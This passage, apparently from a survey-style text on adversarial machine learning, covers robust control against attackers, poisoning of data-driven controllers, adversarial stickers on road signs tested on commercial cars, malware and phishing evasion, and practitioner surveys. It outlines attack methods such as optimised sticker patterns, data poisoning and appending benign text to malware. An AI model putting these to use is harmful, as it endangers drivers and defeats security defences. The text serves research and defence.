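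All these attacks depend on accurate knowledge of the plant. If the covert attacker in the first example thought the factor 1.2 was 1.1, after 20 steps his subtraction would leave an unexplained error of 0.57 per step. Some defenders therefore connect an auxiliary system to the plant and keep its behaviour secret, so the attacker can't calculate what to subtract from its readings. *Zero Dynamics Attack Detection and Isolation in Cyber-Physical Systems with Event-triggered Communication* (2025) uses auxiliary systems that send data only under set conditions to detect attacks based on invariant zeros.

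### H-infinity control and adversarial training

A designer can also choose a controller that limits the damage from undetected attacks. The linear quadratic regulator minimises the average penalty under random noise, which is a poor model of an attacker. H-infinity control, which long predates adversarial training, instead minimises the worst-case ratio of total penalty to total squared disturbance.

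The example with A = 1.2, B = 1, Q = 0.56 and R = 1 shows the difference. For the ordinary gain of 0.7, the worst disturbance is a steady push in one direction. A push of 1 per step leads to a constant deviation of 2 and a penalty of 4.2 per step. The H-infinity controller has a gain of 1.2, which removes each deviation in a single step:

| Gain K | Average penalty, random noise with variance 1 | Average penalty, worst disturbance with mean square 1 |
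|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (linear quadratic regulator) | 1.40 | 4.20 |
| 0.8 | 1.43 | 3.33 |
| 0.9 | 1.51 | 2.80 |
| 1.2 (H-infinity) | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Raising the gain from 0.7 to 0.8 increases the ordinary penalty by 2% but lowers the worst-case penalty by 21%.

H-infinity control has the same structure as adversarial training, since the designer minimises a loss that an attacker maximises. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control*, made the connection explicit by combining random noise w with an attack δ:

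min over K: E[ max over δ: average penalty ], where xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + wₜ + δₜ

The average squared size of the attacker's pushes may not exceed ε, and each push can depend only on what has happened so far. If ε is 0, the solution is the ordinary regulator. Without the random noise, the problem becomes H-infinity control.

Here the best controller and the best attack can both be computed exactly, whereas PGD on a neural network can only search for a bad input. Lee and colleagues first replace the budget with a penalty of γ² per unit of squared disturbance. An equation similar to the one for the ordinary regulator then gives the controller and the attack, and the designer adjusts γ until the attack uses exactly the budget ε. The best attack pushes the state further in the direction it is already heading. For the gain of 0.8 in the table, it makes each new deviation 32% larger.

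A designer who doesn't know A and B might instead train the controller and the attacker in turns, as researchers do with game-playing agents. This can fail even in a linear system. Suppose 3.6 is deducted from the attacker's score per unit of squared disturbance, for which the best controller gain is about 0.9. If training starts with the ordinary gain of 0.7, the attacker can cause a penalty of up to 4.2 per unit, which exceeds the deduction. The attacker can therefore raise its score without limit by using larger disturbances, and its training never converges. Starting with a gain of 0.8 avoids this, because the attacker can then cause a penalty of at most 3.33 per unit.

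### When robustness costs most

Researchers still dispute whether accuracy and robustness must conflict in image classifiers, but for linear controllers they can calculate the cost. Lee and colleagues compared the robust controller with the ordinary one when nobody attacks. Leaving out factors that depend on other properties of the system, they proved that the extra penalty is

at least of order σ²η²/γ⁴ and at most of order σ²/(γ⁴ν)

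where σ² is the variance of the noise. The number ν measures how easily the controller can steer the part of the state that is hardest to reach, and η measures how strongly disturbances can move the system while the ordinary controller is running. The bounds apply when γ is large enough, which means the attacker isn't too strong. Robustness is therefore cheap if the controller can steer every part of the state easily. It is expensive if disturbances can easily move some part of the system despite the ordinary controller.

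They tested this on a system with a position and a velocity. Commands change only the velocity, and each step adds ρ times the velocity to the position, so the controller has little influence on the position when ρ is small. As ρ rose from 0.3 to 1.2, the gap between the ordinary and robust controllers' penalties narrowed steadily. The penalties did not keep falling, because a large ρ also amplifies disturbances.

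In a simulation of a Boeing 747's pitch control, the ordinary controller did best under random noise, and the adversarially robust controller did almost as well. The robust controller did best under the worst-case attack and when the average disturbance drifted slowly up and down. Most real disturbances are neither purely random nor malicious, so the result for drifting disturbances suggests that some robustness can be worthwhile even without an attacker. However, the test used a single linearised model of the aircraft.

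The attacker in these experiments disturbs the system itself, and the controller has access to the true state. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation* (2023) extends the analysis to controllers that estimate the state from measurements. If the state is hard to steer and hard to observe, the two problems compound, and robustness requires giving up even more performance.

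### Poisoning controllers learned from data

Many engineers design controllers directly from recorded data because a mathematical model of the plant would be too costly to build. In 2019, Yuzhe Ma and colleagues poisoned the recorded penalties of a linear-quadratic learner. In *Poisoning Attacks against Data-Driven Control Methods*, Russo and Proutiere (2021) falsified the recorded commands and sensor readings instead.

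Their main target was virtual reference feedback tuning. The engineer sends a series of commands u to the plant, records its outputs, and specifies how the finished system should respond. From this, the method calculates what error signal the controller would have received at each step if the system had already behaved as specified. It then looks for a controller that would have turned those errors into the recorded commands. If the controller is a weighted sum of standard components, the best weights are

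θ = (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹Φᵀu

where Φ contains the output of each component at each step. This is the same formula as for the state of a power grid, so the same attack applies. An attacker who adds Φc to the recorded commands shifts the controller's weights by c, and the controller fits the data exactly as well as before. A good fit is therefore no evidence that the data is genuine.

In Russo and Proutiere's attack, the attacker knows the method and the data but not the plant, and uses gradients to find changes to the data that make the resulting controller fit the original data as badly as possible, much as in the attack on support vector machines. Russo and Proutiere tested the attack on a simulated flexible transmission with 512 recorded steps, using two kinds of commands. The table shows the share of 512 simulations in which the poisoned controller made the system unstable. Change sizes are percentages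 of the l2 norm of the original signal.

| Commands in the experiment | Change to commands | Outputs changed by 1% | Outputs changed by 3.7% | Outputs changed by 5.7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | 10% | 0% | 34.4% | 75.2% |
| Random | 20% | 0% | 54.7% | 88.9% |
| Single pulse | None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Single pulse | 10% | 0.78% | 13.9% | 0.78% |
| Single pulse | 20% | 47.1% | 19.8% | 1.56% |

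Random noise added to the commands worsened the controller's fit far less than the optimised changes did. The results for the single pulse are erratic because the attacker was maximising the fitting error, which is only loosely related to instability. The highest rates of instability occurred with random commands, although a bound in the paper suggests that varied commands, which make the weights easier to estimate, should also make them harder to shift. Russo and Proutiere leave open whether informative data helps the attacker.

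When the attacker changed only the outputs, at most one of the 512 systems became unstable at any setting Russo and Proutiere tried. They therefore recommend strict checks on the recorded commands. This should be practical, because the engineer generates the commands and can keep a separate copy. The simulations had no measurement noise, and the result may not hold for larger changes to the outputs or for an attacker who directly tries to make the system unstable.

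### Proofs for neural controllers

The verification methods for classifiers can also give guarantees for a neural network that controls a plant. Suppose the plant follows xₜ₊₁ = 1.2xₜ + uₜ, and a network π chooses uₜ from a reading that an attacker can change by at most 0.1. The verifier tries to prove that

−1 ≤ 1.2x + π(x + δ) ≤ 1 for every x between −1 and 1 and every δ between −0.1 and 0.1

If this holds, a state that starts between −1 and 1 never leaves that range, so a proof about one step covers any number of steps. This avoids the growing number of cases that makes the total reward of a game-playing agent hard to certify. The linear rule u = −0.7x meets the condition because it keeps the next state between −0.57 and 0.57.

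Such a proof needs an accurate model of the plant as well as the network. The proofs for aircraft collision-avoidance networks in the 2026 verification competition cover only the network's output for a given range of inputs, so they don't guarantee that two aircraft will stay apart. A proof also holds only when δ is within the assumed limit. A replayed recording can differ from the true readings by any amount, so a controller with a valid proof still needs a way to detect replays.

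## Attacks on products in use, from 2016

In a laboratory attack, researchers usually change numbers in a file and feed them directly to a model that they can run as often as they like. An attacker who wants to fool a product may have to work through a camera, without seeing the model, and get past other checks. Since 2016, researchers have tested how many attacks still succeed under these conditions.

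### Printed glasses and road-sign stickers

In 2016 Mahmood Sharif and colleagues printed patterned spectacle frames that made face-recognition networks fail to recognise the wearer or mistake them for someone else. Kevin Eykholt and colleagues attacked road-sign classifiers in 2018 with a method called robust physical perturbations (RP2). According to *The Outline of Deception* (2025), they put printed black-and-white stickers on real signs, which the recognition system then misread. Such physical attacks often need larger changes than digital ones, because the light varies and the sign's shape in the picture changes with the viewing angle.

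A pattern optimised for a single photograph may stop working as soon as the car moves closer. The attacker therefore optimises one pattern over many conditions:

minimise over δ: average over t of loss(t(x + δ), target) + λ × size of δ

where x is a picture of the sign, δ is zero outside the area that the stickers cover, and each t simulates a different distance, angle or lighting. Attackers break randomised defences with the same kind of averaging.

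The choice of loss affects which pattern an attacker selects. Suppose the classifier scores "stop" 2 points above the next class at distances of 5, 15 and 25 metres. Pattern A cuts this lead by 9 points at 5 metres but has no effect further away, while pattern B cuts it by 2.5 points at every distance. A has the larger average effect (3 points against 2.5), but it changes the label at only one distance, and B changes it at all three. If the loss stops falling once the label changes, as in the Carlini-Wagner attack, the attacker will choose B.

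### Tests on commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system. Its altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled one car in real driving conditions, even though the attack was made without access to the car's model. This result is only weak evidence that the attack would work on other cars.

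In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues tested three methods for hiding a sign from a car, RP2 and the later SIB and FTE, on four car models from 2023 and 2024. They crafted each attack on two public object detectors, printed the result and drove towards the sign. They did three runs for each combination of car, sign, method and detector.

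| Sign | Car 1 | Car 2 | Car 3 | Car 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 of 6 attacks worked | 2 of 6 | Car doesn't read this sign | Car doesn't read this sign |
| 25 mph limit | Car doesn't read this sign | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

The two successful attacks hid the stop sign from car 2 in all three runs, and the other 28 never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% when the attacks were transferred to other models in the original papers. The published transfer rates were also a poor guide to which attack would work. RP2, with a rate of 18.9%, fooled car 2, while FTE, with a rate of 89.8%, failed every time.

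Wang and colleagues rebuilt all three attacks because the original code was not public. On the original models, their versions came within three percentage points of the published success rates or exceeded them, so errors in rebuilding the attacks don't explain the failures.

The test conditions may have favoured the cars. For safety, the researchers drove at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a car park, in sunshine. At that speed a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 miles per hour, so it has many more chances to detect the sign. The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is too generous, because it counts all sales by five brands, although they tested only one model from each of four.

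### What a car's memory changes

Three of the four cars (Cars 2, 3 and 4) kept a detected sign in memory until they had passed it. Wang and colleagues showed a sign to a stationary car for one second, hid it for up to a minute, then drove past the spot, and these three cars still displayed the sign correctly. Because one brief detection is enough for such a car to store a sign, an attacker who wants to hide a sign has to prevent detection along the whole approach, while an attacker who wants to fake one has to succeed only once.

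To estimate the effect, the researchers divide the approach into m segments, each just long enough for the car to memorise a sign. If the attack works on a share fⱼ of the frames in segment j, the success rates are

hiding a sign: f₁ × f₂ × … × f_m

creating a sign: 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − f_m)

With five segments and a share of 50% in each, hiding succeeds 3.1% of the time and creating succeeds 96.9% of the time. The formulas treat the segments as independent, but a pattern that works at 20 metres will often work at 15 metres too, so the real gap between the two rates is probably smaller.

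Applied to outdoor tests of the three hiding attacks on public detectors, the hiding formula gives much lower success rates than a simple average over frames:

| Attack | Full knowledge: average over frames | Full knowledge: with memory | Transferred: average over frames | Transferred: with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
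| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

When the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, RP2 hid the sign in nearly every frame beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, where a car with memory would detect it. SIB can also create false signs. Against a system with memory, this succeeded 87.6% of the time with full knowledge of the detector and 64.2% when the attack was transferred. False signs may therefore be the greater danger, but the tests on commercial cars covered only attacks that hide signs.

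Wang and colleagues suggest that memory may be a major reason the attacks failed on commercial cars. Their results only weakly support this, because car 1 resisted every attack without such memory, and car 2, the only car fooled, had it. Differences between the cars' detectors and the public ones may matter more.

### Malware and phishing

Malware authors and phishers make their living by evading detection, whereas few people have a motive to put stickers on stop signs. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues, 2020) explains why attacks on images don't carry over directly to malware. An image is still valid after any change to its pixels, but altered malware must still run and do its damage. If an attacker replaces a command that writes a file with one that reads it, the program no longer does the same thing,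 and there is no obvious way to measure whether the change was small. Adding text to the end of a file is much easier than changing its commands.

In July 2019 the company Skylight Cyber published a way to use this weakness to bypass Cylance's commercial malware classifier. Adding text copied from a legitimate program to a malicious file could make the classifier treat the file as harmless. The method was essentially the same as the good-word attack on spam filters from fifteen years earlier.

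In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that attackers generally use simple tactics. A security company gave them data from its phishing detector, which uses deep learning. In July 2022 the detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 phishing pages, which experts had to check by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers looked closely at a small set of the others. The tricks on these pages had been known for decades, and the researchers found no sign that anyone had used gradients. The paper's companion website has screenshots of 100 evasive pages.

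This sample could easily have missed more sophisticated attacks, because it contains only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. A well-optimised attack would make the detector classify the page as harmless with high confidence. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge in their slides that they cannot yet prove that real attackers don't compute gradients.

They also give economic reasons to expect simple tactics. In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector they couldn't inspect, using as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries but were the last to submit, while the third-place team used 608 and was the first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Query counts therefore don't fully measure what an attack requires, because they leave out people's time. Of the 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences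 from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a monetary cost, and none counted human effort.

A product also rarely consists of a single model. Facebook's spam detection has several layers, and the first of these are meant to stop large-scale attacks such as long series of queries. An attacker has to get past all the layers, and the response is delayed, so the attacker learns little from each attempt.

### Changes that make a valid record

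Many industrial models take tabular data as input, such as records of network connections or loan applications. For these models, a norm is a poor measure of the changes an attacker can make. Suppose three numbers record whether a connection uses the TCP, UDP or ICMP protocol, so that a TCP connection is (1, 0, 0). A gradient attack with an l-infinity budget of 0.2 could produce (0.8, 0.2, 0), which describes no possible connection. An attacker who switches to UDP produces (0, 1, 0), a change five times larger than the budget allows.

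The columns also depend on one another. Ten packets with an average size of 500 bytes must add up to 5,000 bytes. If an attack lowers the average to 450 without changing the total, the record is inconsistent, and a simple check would reject it. The attacker can change the record only by sending different traffic, which changes several columns together.

Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, built a testing tool that takes such constraints into account. After each attack it can round numbers that must be whole and make sure that exactly one category is active. It also gives less weight to implausible results. An altered record at distance D from the original keeps its full weight up to a threshold T, and between T and 2T its weight is

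1 − 0.9 (D − T)/T

where T is twice the number of categorical columns plus the sum of the typical sizes (the absolute medians) of the numerical ones. With T = 20, an attack at a distance of 30 counts for 0.55.

This threshold is lenient. Switching one category changes two numbers, so a record can switch all its categories and still count as fully plausible. The tool also penalizes invalid records only beyond the threshold, so an impossible record close to the original can keep its full weight if nobody has repaired it.

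### What practitioners report

*Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with people at 28 organisations, most of them in fields such as security, finance and healthcare. Ten organisations said poisoning was the attack that would hurt them most, and only two chose adversarial examples. None chose physical attacks, perhaps because none made cars or drones. Twenty-five organisations said whether they protected their machine learning systems, and three of those did. One security analyst said the subject "looks futuristic" compared with ordinary malware and fraudulent email.

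Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems. Twenty-four (17.3%) said yes, but their descriptions varied widely:

| What they described | Replies |
|---|---|
| Evasion or poisoning of a model | 5 |
| Data breaches | 6 |
| Other security problems, such as stolen computing power | 4 |
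| Too little detail to tell | 9 |

Three of the five attacks on models were evasion attacks. In one, job seekers adjusted their applications to suit an automated system. The other two involved image errors in autonomous vehicles, though the people who reported them doubted that the errors were deliberate. In one of the two poisoning cases, employees who feared that automation would replace them sabotaged the labels they were paid to provide. No respondent mentioned an optimised perturbation.

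Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues later surveyed 271 practitioners about what outsiders could do to their systems, which is easier to answer than whether outsiders have done it. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), they reported that 4.1% described a system open to white-box evasion by outsiders, and 34.6% described one open to black-box evasion. Outsiders could reach the training data directly in 6.6% of cases, although many more systems used some public data.

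The number of queries allowed tended towards extremes. Outsiders could make no queries in 36.5% of cases, fewer than 100 in about 15%, and an unlimited number in another 15%. Most published black-box attacks needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, and only 4.8% of participants reported a limit in that range. But systems with higher limits are also exposed, so an attack that takes 1,000 queries would be possible against about 24% of the systems.

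None of these surveys drew a random sample, and people who know little about such attacks may fail to notice them. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals for *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*. Those with a background in security worried more about attacks on models, while a background in machine learning made no clear difference. With so few respondents, this is only weak evidence.

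### Gaps in the incident records

Public records contain few clear cases of malicious attacks on models. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed cases reported as real attacks, mostly from MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Some were tests by academics, with no malice and no one with an obvious motive to carry out the attack. The researchers who checked whether anyone had bought expired web domains to poison image datasets found no such cases.

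The best-known malicious attack, on Microsoft's chatbot Tay, required no mathematics. Microsoft released Tay in 2016, and it learned from its conversations on Twitter. According to Kakkad and colleagues, users sent it harmful messages, and within 24 hours it was posting harmful messages of its own. Four years later, a financial company surveyed by Kumar and colleagues said it worried about poisoning because of Tay.

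The records contain little evidence that this has changed. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, still cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the claim that there is no concrete evidence that real attackers use gradients to evade such detectors.

A lack of reports is weak evidence that attacks don't happen. A company whose detector lets a malicious file through may never find out, and if it does, it still has to distinguish deliberate evasion from an ordinary mistake. Most of the security engineers in the 2020 interviews had no means of detecting attacks on their models. Victims may also prefer to keep quiet, and one person declined to take part in the 2022 survey because of confidentiality. Researchers have good reason to publish successful attacks, so the records probably contain too few malicious attacks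 relative to researchers' demonstrations. They also can't be used to estimate how often attacks succeed, because hardly anyone records failed attempts.

### Whether small perturbations are a useful test

The standard threat model assumes an attacker who has full knowledge of the model and makes a small change within a norm budget. Critics argue that this describes hardly any real attackers. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) finds it unclear how this threat model applies to deployed systems, where attackers have other methods available. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) adds that real attackers usually have the harder task of fooling a whole system they can't inspect, but are helped by not having to keep their changes imperceptible. For example, a phishing page may still fool its victim even if the logo looks slightly odd.

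Defenders of the standard model can reply that it tests a minimum requirement. An attacker who may make large changes may also make small ones, so a classifier with low robust accuracy will do no better under any wider threat model. Grosse and colleagues note in their 2022 survey that the artificial settings researchers study are already hard to solve. High robust accuracy still guarantees little, since a sign with stickers on it lies far outside the usual perturbation budgets.

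This reply works well for pictures, where an attacker who controls the input can make nearly any small change. It fails for malware and tabular data, where most changes within a norm budget are impossible, so a model could fail the test and still resist every feasible attack. Grosse and colleagues also found in 2023 that industrial datasets often have fewer features than research datasets. If adversarial examples arise from many tiny effects that add up, an attacker has far fewer effects to combine in a table with 20 columns than in a picture with thousands of pixels.

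The need for gradients is a weaker objection. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) used gradients to choose which parts of a file to change, but points out that a real attacker could instead try random changes and keep the best. That would take more attempts, so a limit on queries would still help. But an attacker may not have to repeat the search. Someone can compute a sticker once and print it many times, and human Go players learned to beat superhuman programs with a strategy a computer had found.

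Evidence of how attackers behave today also reflects the defences they face. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that attackers choose the easiest method that works, and that defences are therefore worth having even if they stop only attackers with limited knowledge. By the same logic, attackers have little reason to use optimisation until old tricks stop getting phishing pages past detectors.
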